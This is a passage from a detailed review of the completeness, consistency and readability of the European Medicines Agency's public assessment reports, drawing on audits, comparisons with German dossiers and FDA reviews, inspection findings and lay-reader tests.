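One researcher rated every medicine in this audit, and a second independently rated 29 of them. They did not look at the companies' own documents, and assumed that the EPARs reflected them well enough. The study's main conclusion, that the evidence behind orphan medicines is a cause for concern, depends partly on that assumption. Some of the weaknesses are clearly in the trials, such as the lack of a control group in 34 of them, but others may be only in the EPARs. For example, a trial with a sound method of randomisation that was described only briefly would look the same in this audit as a trial with no proper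 method.

Nine years after the Verona article, Erhel, Scanff and Naudet (2020) also reviewed psychiatric medicines. In *The evidence base for psychotropic drugs approved by the European Medicines Agency*, they examined 25 EPARs from 1996 to 2016, covering 27 authorisations of 13 drugs. They had registered their plan in advance, and two of them extracted the data independently. Seven of the EPARs contained all the data needed to calculate effect sizes. The other 18 lacked enough data to calculate them directly for 89 trials.

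The paper gives the total as 137 trials, but its breakdown adds up to 154, so the 89 trials with insufficient data made up between 58% and 65% of the total. The researchers asked EMA for the companies' reports on those 89 trials, and a year later had received enough to complete the data for 19. They added five trials from their own earlier work and worked backwards from p-values where they could. Even so, they couldn't calculate an effect size for 67 of the 266 comparisons between a drug and placebo or another treatment.

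Information on side effects was also incomplete. Six of the 27 approvals had no figures comparing the new drug's safety with placebo, although two of those six had a comparison in words. Companies excluded suicidal people from 48 of the 137 trials. Erhel and colleagues found no information on whether suicidal people could take part in the other 89, which a doctor would want to know before prescribing an antidepressant to a severely ill patient.

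Their best-known finding, which is about the drugs rather than the reports, is that 21 of 26 approvals had no trial evidence that the new drug was better than an existing one. EU law doesn't generally require such evidence, so its absence is not a fault in an EPAR. For nine of those approvals, however, a trial had included both the new drug and an established one, but the EPAR did not compare patients' results on the two. The assessors used the established drug only to confirm that the trial could detect a real effect.

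### Differences between reports on similar medicines

Erhel and colleagues blamed part of their difficulty on a lack of standardisation among EPARs, especially for side effects, which some reports gave as numbers and others only in words. Some variation is reasonable, since a report on an injection for agitation doesn't need the same content as one on a pill to help people stop smoking.

Biosimilars allow a cleaner test of the reports. A biosimilar is a close copy of a biological medicine, which is one made in living cells. The copy can't be identical, so the company has to show that the remaining differences don't matter, first by comparing the two products in the laboratory and then, usually, in patients. When several companies copy the same original, their assessors have much the same questions to answer, so their EPARs should cover much the same topics.

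Alsamil, Giezen and colleagues (2021), in *Type and Extent of Information on (Potentially Critical) Quality Attributes*, applied this test to the EPARs of seven copies of adalimumab, an antibody that treats arthritis and other inflammatory diseases. They listed 77 measurable features of the molecule, such as its amino acid sequence, the sugars attached to it and how strongly it binds to its target. They classed 31 as potentially critical, meaning a difference might change the medicine's effects in patients.

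The most complete of the seven EPARs covered 58 of the 77 features, and the least complete covered 27. Assessors covered the critical features more consistently, with between 20 and 27 in each report. The only features that appeared in all seven reports were 16 critical ones. Only four of the 18 critical features that concern the molecule's structure appeared in every report.

The assessors usually stated whether a feature was similar to the original but rarely gave the measurements. The reports included test results for about 1% of the structural features they mentioned and 9% of the functional ones. In one of the few exceptions, the EPAR for the copy called MSB11022 stated that one type of attached sugar made up 1.9% to 2.5% of the total, against 5.3% to 12.0% in the original. The assessors called this difference minor. They may well have been right, because studies have found that small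 changes in this sugar don't affect how the body handles the drug. But the copy's highest value was less than half the original's lowest, and a reader who saw only the word "minor" would probably imagine a smaller gap.

Alsamil and colleagues suggested that the reports varied because different people wrote them. The seven products had rapporteurs and co-rapporteurs from 11 countries. Their explanation is plausible, since EMA assessed all seven under the same standards and against the same original product, but the study didn't test it. Testing it would require comparing several reports by the same national team.

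A broader review, *An update on the clinical evidence that supports biosimilar approvals in Europe* (Mielke, Jilma and colleagues, 2018), found similar unevenness in the clinical part of the reports. It covered all 37 biosimilars then approved, which came from 23 separate applications because companies often sell one product under several names. Mielke worked for the drug company Novartis. Companies that plan to develop a biosimilar also read these reports to learn what EMA has accepted before.

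The review paid particular attention to equivalence margins. In a trial that is meant to show two products are alike, researchers set a limit in advance on how far apart the results may be. In several arthritis trials, for example, the proportions of patients who improved could differ by up to 15 percentage points. If the margin is too wide, an inferior copy can pass, so readers need to know how the company chose it. The review's table of margins, sorted here by the year of approval, covers the 19 applications that had a comparative trial of efficacy:

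| Year of approval | Applications | Full justification in the EPAR | Justification mentioned or partly explained | No information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2014 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 2016–2017 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

All five reports that let an outsider recalculate the margin were recent. But four of the ten recent reports still gave no justification, so the writers had not adopted a common practice.

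Mielke and colleagues also found that EPARs sometimes omitted the assumptions behind a trial's sample size. For Cyltezo, one of the adalimumab copies, the company recalculated the number of patients it needed while the trial was running. This can be a sound method, but the EPAR gave no details of how the company had done it. Many reports also lacked the trial's number in the EU register, which readers need to look the trial up, and some of the numbers given were wrong.

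Assessors also differed on whether evidence about switching patients from the original to the copy was relevant. EMA leaves advice on switching to the member states, and the EPAR for Imraldi accordingly described a switching study as not required by the EU. The EPAR for Abasaglar, a copy of a long-acting insulin, introduced its switching data with the word "importantly". An outside reader can't tell whether the difference had a scientific reason or the two writers had different views.

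### Whether the reports have improved

National health technology assessment bodies also rely on the trial results in EPARs. From 2010, EMA worked to improve the reports with EUnetHTA, the network through which these bodies then cooperated. The project looked at what the bodies needed from an EPAR, and EMA revised its templates for assessors as part of it.

None of the audits measured what difference this made. The orphan-medicine study pooled reports from every year up to 2012, and the psychiatric study pooled two decades of them. Neither published a comparison of older and newer reports that would show a change.

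The biosimilar review is the best evidence of a trend. Mielke and colleagues judged most of the newer reports more detailed and better organised than the earliest. Nearly all the newer reports included a summary table of the phase III results, which made key figures quicker to find. The table of margins is consistent with this trend. But the numbers are small, and the review covers a single class of medicines that hardly existed in the EU before 2006. EMA and the companies were learning how to assess biosimilars during those years, so the reports might have become fuller even without new templates.

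The adalimumab reports are more recent (April 2017 to February 2020) but still differed widely. The authors did not attribute this variation to the reports' age. The report with the fewest features could in theory have been the oldest, but the assessors all had a settled set of guidelines by then.

The audits suggest that EPARs had become better organised and somewhat fuller by the late 2010s, but were still inconsistent. They don't show how good the reports are now, because the newest report they covered is from early 2020 and EMA's current template is from 2025. The Leqembi report of 2024 gives fuller results for its main outcome than many of the orphan-medicine reports did, but the medicine was unusually contested, so the assessors had strong reason to be thorough.

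Several auditors wanted a fixed list of what every EPAR must contain. Medical journals have had such a list for trial reports, CONSORT, since the 1990s, and Mielke and colleagues proposed an equivalent for biosimilars. Their checklist covers the planning of each trial (including the sample size calculation, the margin and the method of analysis), the results, and the uncertainties that remain at approval. Erhel and colleagues asked EMA to include a meta-analysis in each report and to release the combined data in a structured form.

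A checklist would take little work, but it would conflict with EMA's current instructions, which let assessors leave out data they don't consider necessary. There is a good argument for that freedom, since EPARs can already be very long and a mandatory list could add pages without making the reasoning clearer. Most of the items are short, though. A standard deviation takes a few characters, and a trial's registration number takes one line. A meta-analysis is a much larger request, because assessors would have to do a new analysis.

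### Missing, deleted or never submitted

A figure may be missing from an EPAR because the company never produced it, because the assessors saw it and left it out, or because EMA deleted it as commercially confidential. The first may point to a weak trial and the second to careless or overly brief writing, and only in the third case has EMA hidden something.

Auditors sometimes don't separate what wasn't done from what wasn't reported. Picavet and colleagues wrote that companies had sought EMA's advice on their trial plans for just one in four of the 78 approved uses of orphan medicines. Companies had sought advice for 22 uses and not for 15, and the EPARs had no information on this for the other 41. Leaving out those 41, the share was 59%. Several of their other counts also combine "no" with "not reported". For example, 47 trials either lacked an advance calculation of the number of patients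 needed or had one that was left out of the EPAR.

A blank in an auditor's table can even mean that the EPAR criticised the company on that point. Mielke and colleagues recorded no information on why the company behind Erelzi, a copy of the arthritis drug etanercept, had chosen a margin of 18 percentage points. Elsewhere in the review, they explain that the EPAR called this margin too wide and "not sufficiently justified". The committee accepted the result anyway, because the two products were similar enough to have met a limit of 10 points. The assessors had therefore dealt with the margin openly, and it was the company that had failed to justify it.

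EMA may have deleted the missing laboratory measurements for adalimumab because they are close to the manufacturing details it expects to be confidential, but the assessors may equally have considered a verdict of "similar" to be enough. Alsamil and colleagues warned that the company may still have submitted a feature that the report omits, and regulators may still have assessed it. Missing standard deviations are much harder to explain by confidentiality, because companies had published 76 of the 108 orphan-medicine trials in scientific journals and could hardly claim that figures already in print were secret.

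For nearly every item on the checklist for biosimilars, Mielke and colleagues could point to an EPAR that reported it well. The EPAR for Abasaglar gave the full sample size calculation, the one for the infliximab copy Flixabi justified the margin, and the one for the fertility drug Ovaleap charted the flow of patients through the main trial. Since EMA could publish these details for one company's product, commercial secrecy is again unlikely to be the usual reason other reports omit them.

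In other cases, the missing explanation was public elsewhere. The assessors of GP2017, another adalimumab copy, reported minor differences in how it bound to its target on the surface of cells, but their EPAR omitted the company's argument that the differences didn't matter. The company had already published test results on the question, so the omission did not protect confidential information.

Heavy deletion is easy to see. Perehudoff showed a Swedish agency report on rimonabant, an obesity drug later withdrawn over safety concerns, in which only 3 of 68 pages were readable. Readers of such a document can ask for the missing material, but they have no warning that anything is missing when an EPAR simply doesn't mention a result.

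We can also learn little from these audits about medicines that failed. The orphan and biosimilar studies covered only approved products, and Erhel and colleagues found just two refusals in psychiatry. They identified 29 applications from public EPARs, while a team with access to refused and unpublished applications had counted 46 in psychiatry between 1995 and 2014. The two counts used different criteria, so the difference between them isn't the number of applications the auditors couldn't see, but there were evidently some.

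Clues like these can only make one explanation for a particular missing figure more likely than another. To find out whether the company had the figure and whether the assessors saw it, a researcher needs a fuller record of the same trial.

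## Comparisons with fuller records of the same trials

An audit can show that an EPAR gives no results on patients' quality of life, but only a longer record of the same trial can show whether there were any and what they were. The trial may have been weak because the company never asked patients how they felt, or the EPAR may have left out a result that doctors and patients would want to know, such as that patients felt worse on the new drug.

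Most comparisons involving EPARs count the items that the longer record contains and the EPAR lacks. This proves that the missing information existed, but the comparisons don't report whether the missing results were good or bad for the drug. They are therefore better evidence of how much is missing than of whether EMA leaves out unfavourable results.

The fullest record of a trial is normally the company's clinical study report. *Completeness of Reporting of Patient-Relevant Clinical Trial Outcomes* compared the study reports of 101 trials with journal articles and with entries in trial registries, the public databases where researchers record their trials. *Why clinical study reports really matter* (Köhler and Wieseler, 2018) says the study reports gave complete information on 86% of outcomes, compared with 39% for the articles and registries together. That comparison left out EPARs, but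 a later one from the same German institute included them.

### The documents that German law makes public

Since 2011, a German law, AMNOG, has required companies to submit a dossier on each new drug when it reaches the market. The Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), a health technology assessment body, uses the dossier to judge whether the drug is better than an appropriate existing treatment, and this judgement affects the drug's price. The dossier normally includes the full study report, and the company must analyse every outcome that matters directly to patients, such as survival, symptoms and quality of life. IQWiG publishes its assessment, and the committee that makes the final decision puts most of the dossier online.

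A team at IQWiG led by Beate Wieseler used these documents to measure what is missing from the usual public sources, and published the results in the *BMJ* in 2015. The team started with 27 dossiers from January 2011 to February 2013 and kept the 15 that contained suitable studies. These covered 15 drugs and 22 studies. EPARs were available for all 15 drugs, and journal articles for 21 of the 22 studies. All 22 studies had registry entries, but only 11 entries contained results.

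The team checked each document for eight items on a study's methods and 11 on its results. Three of the results items described the patients at the start of the study, and the other eight were patient-relevant outcomes. The team rated each item as either complete or incomplete. Mezher (2015), in *Study Claims German Dossier Requirements Could Improve Open Access to Trial Data*, reported the figures for each type of source, though those for EPARs were approximate.

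| Source | Methods items complete | Results items complete |
|---|---|---|
| EPARs alone | About half | Less than a third |
| Journal articles alone | 67% | 41% |
| Registry entries alone | Less than half | About a fifth |
| All three together | 75% | 52% |
| German documents | About 90% | About 90% |

A short journal article contained more complete results than an EPAR many times as long. One likely reason is that journals have the CONSORT checklist and EPARs have no equivalent. Mezher also noted that EPARs don't have to report secondary outcomes, where companies often put symptoms and quality of life.

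The gap was much wider for patients in the approved group. EMA often approves a medicine for only some of the people who took part in the trials, such as those with more severe disease, and doctors then need the results for that subgroup. The study included 13 such subgroups. For patient-relevant outcomes in these subgroups, the three conventional sources together gave complete results for 5% of items, and the German documents for 70%. EPARs alone can hardly have done better than 5%, because any complete result in an EPAR would have counted towards the combined figure.

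An EPAR can therefore explain why EMA restricted a medicine to certain patients without showing how much the medicine helps those patients. The Leqembi report was more informative because it gave detailed results for the narrower group.

IQWiG was grading its own documents, using items it needs for its own work, so it isn't surprising that they came first. Köhler and Wieseler, who both work at IQWiG, declare that the institute depends on full access to trial data and that they support making study reports public. The scoring was also strict, since a result with one missing number counted the same as no result at all. The team considered the small sample the study's main limitation.

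Some of the missing results may also not have existed when the CHMP adopted its report. German rules require companies to analyse the approved subgroup, and a company might not do so until it knows which patients EMA has chosen. The absence of those results from the EPAR would not mean that the assessors had left them out. This explanation is much less convincing for results from the whole trial population, which the company would normally have had when it applied.

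Rüdig, Kranz and colleagues (2025), in *Unpublizierte Daten aus klinischen Studien zu Arzneimitteln*, give a more favourable account of EPARs than one would expect from the percentages, although they too work at IQWiG. They write that reports from EMA and its US counterpart describe trial designs in detail, explain the weaknesses and present extensive results. They say the missing results are mainly those for quality of life and symptoms, especially when the company planned these as exploratory outcomes, and those for subgroups that didn't affect approval. Both gaps result from the limits of EMA's task.

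### Omitted negative findings

Some comparisons show how missing information can affect a conclusion. In 2012, IQWiG assessed the diabetes drug linagliptin against an older drug, glimepiride. An article in *The Lancet* had reported that fewer patients on linagliptin had episodes of low blood sugar. It also reported fewer strokes in a selected group of these patients, according to Rüdig and colleagues.

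The study report suggested that the difference in low blood sugar may have come from how the drugs were used rather than from the drugs themselves. Almost all the episodes happened in the first 12 weeks, when doctors were raising the dose of glimepiride to bring patients' blood sugar down to a low target. Patients on linagliptin took a fixed dose and had no such target. The trial had compared two ways of treating diabetes as well as two drugs, so it couldn't show that linagliptin itself was safer.

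For regorafenib, a bowel cancer drug, the missing information was about patients' quality of life. The trial data showed longer survival but also severe side effects. The company had collected patients' own quality-of-life ratings, but IQWiG couldn't interpret the company's first analyses. A second assessment found that patients on regorafenib rated their quality of life clearly lower than the comparison group did. Rüdig and colleagues think this calls the drug's overall added benefit into question.

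The best-known case is the flu drug oseltamivir (Tamiflu). In 2006, the Cochrane Collaboration, a network that reviews medical evidence, concluded that drugs of this type reduced flu complications. It later asked the manufacturer for all its data and found that 60% of the patient data from the trials had never been published. Its updated review found insufficient evidence that the drugs reduced complications or hospital admissions. By then, the UK alone had spent £424 million on stockpiles, according to Köhler and Wieseler.

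In these cases, a fuller record weakened a favourable account from a journal article or a company's analysis. The cases show why omissions matter, but they are not evidence that EMA omitted the same findings from its reports.

The most direct evidence about how EPARs report harms comes from a comparison with reports from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes its reviewers' documents after approving a drug. Schroll, Abdel-Sattar and Bero (2015), in *The Food and Drug Administration reports provided more data*, compared the two agencies' reports on 27 new drugs approved in 2011 and 2012. They found detailed information on harms in 25 of the FDA's reports (93%) and seven of EMA's (26%).

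Companies usually submit much the same main trials to both agencies, so EMA could probably have published far more about harms than it did. But an EPAR that lacks detailed tables of side effects can still name a drug's most serious risk. The study is good evidence that EPARs from those years gave little detail about harms, but only weak evidence that EMA played harms down. We can't tell from a count of reports with detailed information whether the missing details would have made the drugs look worse.

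The IQWiG study has the same problem. EPARs omitted many patient-relevant outcomes, and some of those results were probably unfavourable, but the study didn't test whether unfavourable results were more likely to be missing. A researcher could test this by listing every outcome in a set of study reports, marking each result as good or bad for the drug, and checking which results the EPARs included. The study reports are available for many recent medicines. *Transparency of Regulatory Data Across the European Medicines Agency, Health Canada* (2021) found that EMA and the Canadian regulator routinely publish them.

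EMA prints formal dissents, like the one on Leqembi, with the report, so they are less likely to be left out than side effects are. But if a doubt never led to a dissent, assessors may leave it out of the benefit-risk section. An outside researcher would need the committee's earlier reports or minutes to see how often assessors left out an important doubt. Separately, a finding can be in the assessment report but not in the leaflet that patients receive.

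### What EPARs disclosed and journals left out

EMA can arrange inspections of the hospitals and companies that ran a trial. Inspectors check whether the hospitals and companies followed good clinical practice, the rules on protecting participants and recording data properly. Inspections usually happen after the trial has ended, when the company applies for authorisation. Some are routine, and others follow a specific concern about the application. EMA doesn't routinely publish the inspection reports, but an EPAR may describe what the inspectors found.

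Terré, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Concordance between European medicine agency good clinical practice inspections and medical literature*, checked whether journal articles reported these findings. They screened 285 EPARs on applications that the EU had refused or companies had withdrawn. Of these, 57 mentioned an inspection, and those 57 covered 74 trials. Journals had published 58 of the trials, in 61 articles.

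Only one of the 61 articles mentioned the inspection findings. It was about naproxcinod, a drug for arthritis of the knee, and said that the researchers had excluded one site "due to quality issues". According to the EPAR, that site had failed to obtain informed consent and had recruited its own staff or their associates as participants.

For 26 of the articles, the EPAR indicated that the inspection had cast doubt on the data's reliability. None of the 26 mentioned this, and no journal had issued a correction, retraction or expression of concern about it. Six of these articles had appeared in *The New England Journal of Medicine* and two in *The Lancet*.

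Some of the findings were serious:

- **Masitinib (a rare stomach and bowel tumour).** Inspectors found critical deficiencies at two sites, which had treated 22 of the 43 patients in the pivotal trial. They could not recommend that the CHMP use the data.
- **Anamorelin (weight loss in lung cancer).** The trials had not systematically recorded which other medicines patients took. Some of those medicines, such as steroids, can cause weight gain, so the assessors couldn't rule out that they had affected the result.
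- **Ceftobiprole (skin infections).** Inspectors recommended excluding the data from two of the four sites they visited. Each new round of checks had led to more exclusions, and the EPAR called the conduct of the whole trial "questionable".

These doubts also affect research that relies on the articles. Half of the 26 articles had been cited at least 135 times, and half had been used in at least five meta-analyses. A doctor who read such a meta-analysis would have no warning that a regulator had doubted part of the data.

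Timing partly explains why the journal articles don't mention the inspection findings. Of the 61 articles, 47 were published before the EPAR, and at least 17 of those also came out before the inspection, so they couldn't have included the findings at first. The researchers or the journals could have added a correction later, but it isn't clear whose job that was. EMA's role is to assess the application, not to correct the medical literature, and a journal editor may never see the EPAR.

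The EPARs were incomplete too. Of the 57 that mentioned an inspection, 26 didn't say how serious the findings were and 39 didn't say how many there were. In ten cases, Terré and colleagues couldn't tell whether the findings had affected the reliability of the data. Some EPARs reported critical findings, which EMA defines as totally unacceptable, but still concluded that the data were reliable. EMA doesn't have to mention inspections in EPARs, so readers can't tell how many of the other 228 applications had one.

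The study covered only failed applications, which the researchers chose because they expected to find more problems there. EMA has good reason to describe a damaging inspection in these cases because it helps to justify a negative opinion, whereas the same finding would make a positive opinion harder to defend. The study therefore can't show whether EPARs on approved medicines are equally frank.

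The EPAR for the antidepressant agomelatine did disclose unsuccessful trials. According to the approved text for doctors, which is part of the EPAR, agomelatine beat placebo in six of ten short trials. In two others, an older antidepressant beat placebo but agomelatine didn't. The last two were inconclusive because neither drug beat placebo. Several of the unsuccessful trials had not appeared in journals when the EU authorised agomelatine in 2009, so a doctor who read only the journals would have had too favourable a view of the drug.

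Journals did better than EPARs in IQWiG's figures but worse in the inspection study because the two measured different things. Someone preparing a meta-analysis needs both sources, since journal articles gave more complete numbers and EPARs were more likely to include a regulator's reasons for distrusting those numbers.

### Public reports from other regulators

Longer reports aren't always easier to use. Schroll and colleagues found that the FDA spread its material on a drug across several documents, while EMA put its account in one. The page numbers in the FDA's table of contents also didn't match those in the file. Neither agency's reports gave trial registry numbers, which would have helped readers find other accounts of the same trials.

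They also judged that all but one of the reports contained enough information for a meta-analysis. This result is more favourable than that of the psychiatric audit by Erhel and colleagues, which included much older reports and tried to calculate an effect size for every comparison. A report could easily fail that audit and still be usable in a meta-analysis, which may need only one outcome from one trial.

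EPARs do best in comparisons of how regulators explain their decisions. *Can Standardisation of the Public Assessment Report Improve Benefit-Risk Communication?* (Keyter, Salek and colleagues, 2020) compared public reports from EMA, the FDA, Health Canada and the Australian regulator with a template for explaining a decision. The reports covered three new drugs, for diabetes, migraine and cancer. In the template, the regulator lists the benefits and harms, discusses the uncertainties and explains how much each effect mattered.

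An effects table and a section on the relative importance of the benefits and harms appeared only in the EPARs. The FDA and Australian reports discussed the balance in prose without weighing the individual effects. The Canadian reports had no section that listed the benefits or the risks. The EPARs listed the trials but didn't record the key benefits or risks found in each one, and they didn't describe how other regulators had assessed the same drug.

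This comparison was small, and the Australian report on the cancer drug wasn't available. It mainly covered whether each report had a place for each kind of information, and an assessor can fill in a section on importance without giving convincing reasons. The layout still matters in practice because regulators with fewer staff often rely on other agencies' public reports when making their own decisions. Keyter and colleagues wanted to find a good format for South Africa's regulator.

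The Canadian reports in that study are called Summary Basis of Decision documents. Technical writers at Health Canada draft them from the reviewers' report, then revise them after comments from the review team and the company. *Quality and Quantity of Information in Summary Basis of Decision Documents* (Habibi and Lexchin, 2014) scored 161 of them, covering 456 trials, on 14 pieces of information a doctor might want.

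| Type of information | Average score, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| Basic facts about the trial, such as the number of patients | 71% |
| Benefits and risks | 53% |
| Patients' characteristics, such as age and sex | 40% |

Some of the gaps were large. The document for the vaccine Synflorix stated that Health Canada had based its decision on 11 studies but described only two. Almost none of the documents said whether patients on the new drug were more likely to leave the trial than those in the comparison group, which can be a sign of side effects.

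Habibi and Lexchin also describe an earlier comparison of three summaries with the FDA's files on the same drugs. Health Canada later issued safety warnings about these drugs, and the summaries didn't contain enough information to alert readers to the problems. The comparison is stronger evidence than a completeness score because it links missing information to harms that proved important. But it covered only three drugs, and the summaries were pilot versions.

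A high completeness score is little evidence that a trial was done well. The Canadian summary for the antibiotic ceftobiprole scored 78.6%, among the highest of the 161, although the EU regulator questioned the conduct of the trial in its EPAR after repeated exclusions of data. The Canadian checklist had no item for inspection findings, so a summary could score well whether or not it warned readers about unreliable data.

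Readers may compare two regulators' reports in the hope of learning why they reached different decisions on the same drug. They can at least compare the outcomes. EMA describes an analysis, based mostly on EPARs and FDA reviews, that found a high degree of agreement between EU and US decisions. But two agencies can approve the same drug for different patients. *Discrepancies in the therapeutic indications granted* found that this happened often with new cancer drugs over a three-year period.

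The differences weren't more common when the evidence was weak, for example when the pivotal trial had no control group. The researchers also couldn't explain the differences by how complete the data were when each agency assessed them. They thought differences in the agencies' policies were a more likely cause. If so, a careful reader could find nearly the same evidence in both reports and still not learn why the decisions differed. An EPAR explains how the CHMP applied EU policy to one medicine, but the CHMP has little reason to explain how the FDA's policy would have led to a different decision.

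### EMA's doubts and national decisions

EPARs describe the uncertainties that remain at approval, and these might help predict whether national bodies will later judge a medicine worth paying for. They can only partly predict this, because those bodies also consider how the medicine compares with existing treatment.

National bodies also differ from one another. IQWiG and England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assessed the cancer drug palbociclib at the same time. NICE accepted that it might prolong survival, despite the uncertainty, while IQWiG found no such advantage. Both bodies could read the same EPAR, so no one could have predicted both conclusions from EMA's list of uncertainties alone.

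Part of the difference came from access to data. According to Rüdig and colleagues, the German assessment could use data that the company had censored in the English one. Because the company had to disclose these data in Germany, its claim that they were confidential is hard to accept.

*Joint HTAb-regulatory perspectives on understanding evidence challenges* (Heads of HTA Agencies Group and EMA, 2025) reports on workshops where EMA and the national bodies tried to better understand each other's doubts and how each side deals with gaps in the evidence. If national bodies told EMA early which missing results caused them the most difficulty, assessors could include those results in the EPAR whenever the company had already supplied them.

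The EU has also begun joint assessments of how new medicines compare with existing treatments. Rüdig and colleagues expect that these could make almost complete trial data available in English, including results for the patient groups relevant to different countries. Researchers could then compare EPARs with a much better record than the German documents, which are only partly in English. In late 2025, it was still unclear whether companies could block publication of some of the data as trade secrets.

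## Tests and interviews with the people who read the reports

Even a complete report is of little use to readers who can't find the part they need or who misunderstand it. The best evidence on this is about the lay summary, because researchers have given it to members of the public and asked them questions about it. For the long assessment report, there are only some surveys and interviews with a few experts.

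### How EMA designed the lay summary

Each early EPAR began with an abstract that EMA intended for the public, but the agency later admitted that the abstracts were often too technical. When the 2004 law required an understandable summary, EMA dropped the abstracts and set out its plans for a replacement in a six-page reflection paper, *EPAR summary for the public* (2006).

The new summary was for the "average layperson", who might know nothing about the disease or its treatment. EMA assumed that better-informed patients would read the scientific part of the EPAR. The summary was to be two pages of questions and answers, and EMA would have it translated into every official EU language. The scientific part remained only in English, so well-informed patients who don't read English can read only the summary.

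The first template had a question for each main topic, from how the medicine works to why the EU approved it. Writers also had to make clear whether the medicine cures, prevents or only eases a disease.

EMA consulted on the paper for four weeks over Christmas. The European Medicines Agency's *Overview of comments received on reflection paper* (2006) lists replies from four organisations, all drug companies or their trade associations. One association, EFPIA, suggested testing model summaries before the launch on lay people from outside EMA's patient working group, whose members had already seen a lot of medical language. EMA answered that its approach to readability testing was still under discussion. The CHMP adopted the paper on 26 January 2006, and a week later EMA announced in its *EPAR summaries for the public* (2006) that it had begun publishing the summaries.

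EMA relied on reviewers instead of tests. Blake (2014) described the process to patient organisations in *EPAR summaries*. EMA's medical writers draft the text from the assessment report and the product information, using a style guide and a glossary. EMA's product team, the rapporteurs, the company and a patient or consumer organisation then comment. The patient reviewers don't receive the source documents, so they can judge whether the summary makes sense by itself. EMA estimated that about half of their comments led to changes.

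This review is useful, but it can't replace a test. Someone who reviews texts for EMA probably reads more carefully than an ordinary visitor to the website. Reviewers can also approve a sentence they have misunderstood.

### The Bondronat test

*European Public Assessment Report (EPAR) summaries for the public* (Raynor and Bryant, 2013) reports the kind of test EFPIA had suggested. The test used the summary for Bondronat, a medicine for people whose breast cancer has spread to their bones or who have high levels of calcium in the blood because of a tumour.

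The researchers recruited 40 members of the public around Leeds, England, and tested them in four rounds of ten. They excluded health professionals, people with the disease and their carers, since prior knowledge could have helped them answer. Each participant read the summary. An interviewer then asked 19 questions, and the participant had to find each answer in the text and explain it in their own words.

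A point passed if 90% of participants found it and 90% of those understood it. This is the target in EU guidance for package leaflets, which companies have to test on readers. EMA does not have to test the summaries it writes itself.

The original summary passed on 6 of the 19 points both on paper and on screen, though not the same 6. After Raynor rewrote it, the paper version passed on 14 points and the screen version on 16.

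The explanation of the report's purpose was one of the worst failures. In the paper version, seven of the ten participants found it, but none of the seven understood it. EMA had put the explanation in italics in a box at the top, and one participant said people would skip this as "the boring bit". Raynor moved it into the main text under its own heading. In the next round, nine people found it and all nine understood it.

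The table gives the number of people out of ten who found each point, followed by the number who understood it.

| Point | Original, paper | Original, screen | Revised, paper | Revised, screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the report | 7 / 0 | 6 / 0 | 9 / 9 | 9 / 9 |
| Who made the decision | 10 / 1 | 9 / 0 | 9 / 9 | 10 / 9 |
| What the committee decided | 10 / 10 | 9 / 8 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 9 |
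| That it weighed benefits and risks | 7 / 7 | 3 / 3 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| What the tablets can do to the food pipe | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| How many people got a fever | 10 / 3 | 10 / 9 | 10 / 8 | 10 / 9 |
| How the drug prevents fractures | 10 / 9 | 10 / 9 | 8 / 7 | 7 / 6 |

Readers of the original learned that the committee had approved Bondronat, but hardly any could explain who had made the decision. Only three could find on screen what the committee had weighed up. This matters because explaining the decision is one of the summary's main purposes, and the package leaflet doesn't cover it. The result for the side effect on the food pipe is more worrying for patients, because everyone found the passage about it but nobody could explain it.

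Most of the changes were ordinary editing. Raynor added numbered sections and a list of contents, split long sentences, and replaced "hypercalcaemia" with "high calcium levels". He also put the results of each study next to its description. The changes didn't improve every result, and readers did somewhat worse when asked how the drug prevents fractures.

The test has several weaknesses. It covered one summary in one language. With ten people in a round, one person could decide whether a point passed. In four cases Raynor and Bryant counted eight out of nine as a pass, although that is 89%. On the question about fever, three people understood the original on paper and nine understood it on screen. The screen layout may have helped, but two groups of ten can also differ that much by chance.

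Raynor also helped to choose the 19 questions and then rewrote the summary to address the ones people had failed. A fresh set of questions would have been a harder test of the new version. Both authors had an interest in showing that testing works, because Raynor co-founded and Bryant managed Luto Research, the company that ran the interviews and sells such services.

Even so, the largest differences are too big to be due to chance. None of the 20 people who read an original version understood the purpose of the report, compared with 18 of the 20 who read a revised one. In an earlier Danish study by Askehave and Zethsen, which Raynor and Bryant describe, most lay readers didn't find the summaries understandable and useful.

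In Leeds, 32 of the 40 participants thought the information would be useful, but some weren't sure it would be useful to them personally. Raynor and Bryant wondered whether EMA should write for patients and patient groups instead of the general public. Patients might also have scored better, because they would already know something about the disease.

### What EMA changed

EMA's staff had encouraged the Leeds study, and the agency was planning a new template before the article appeared. In *EPAR summary template*, Glanville proposed the changes for autumn 2012 and wrote that "user testing findings" supported several of them. He didn't name the test, but it was probably the Leeds study, because the interviews began in 2010 and the changes are close to what Raynor and Bryant recommended. The new template opened with what the medicine is for, put each study's results right after its description,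 and referred readers to the leaflet for practical advice.

EMA revised the summaries a second time in November 2017. Scanlan (2017), in *Medicine overview*, reported that patients had complained that the introduction was too long, the text mentioned too many committees, and the name "EPAR summary" meant nothing to outsiders. EMA changed the title to "An overview of [medicine] and why it is authorised in the EU", cut the introduction, and removed the references to committees and regulatory procedures.

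To clear up the confusion over who made the decision, Raynor and Bryant had explained who sat on the committee. EMA instead removed the committee from the overview. This made the overview easier to read, and someone choosing a treatment may not miss the committee, but a reader who wants to know who judged the evidence now has to look elsewhere. The new title states the document's purpose, which nobody tested in Leeds had understood. The test used the old format, so its scores don't measure how well people understand the present one.

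### Cancer drugs: what patients and doctors are told

A summary can be easy to understand and still leave out the most important information. In *Communication of anticancer drug benefits and related uncertainties to patients and clinicians*, Davis, Wagner and colleagues (2023) compared the assessment report for each of the 29 new cancer drugs that the EU first authorised from 2017 to 2019 with the three shorter texts that go with it: the summary of product characteristics for doctors, the lay summary and the package leaflet. The drugs had 32 approved uses.

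In the assessment reports, EMA's assessors openly raised doubts about the reliability or relevance of the evidence of benefit for 31 of the 32 uses. In eight cases they couldn't agree that the benefits outweighed the risks. For 23 uses there was no evidence that the drug lengthened life or improved its quality, and EMA relied on indirect measures such as whether tumours shrank.

Much less of this reached doctors and patients. The table shows how many of the 32 texts of each kind gave the information.

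| Information | Text for doctors | Lay summary | Package leaflet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design of the main studies, described accurately | 31 | 24 | 0 |
| Benefits, consistent with the assessment report | 31 | 25 | 0 |
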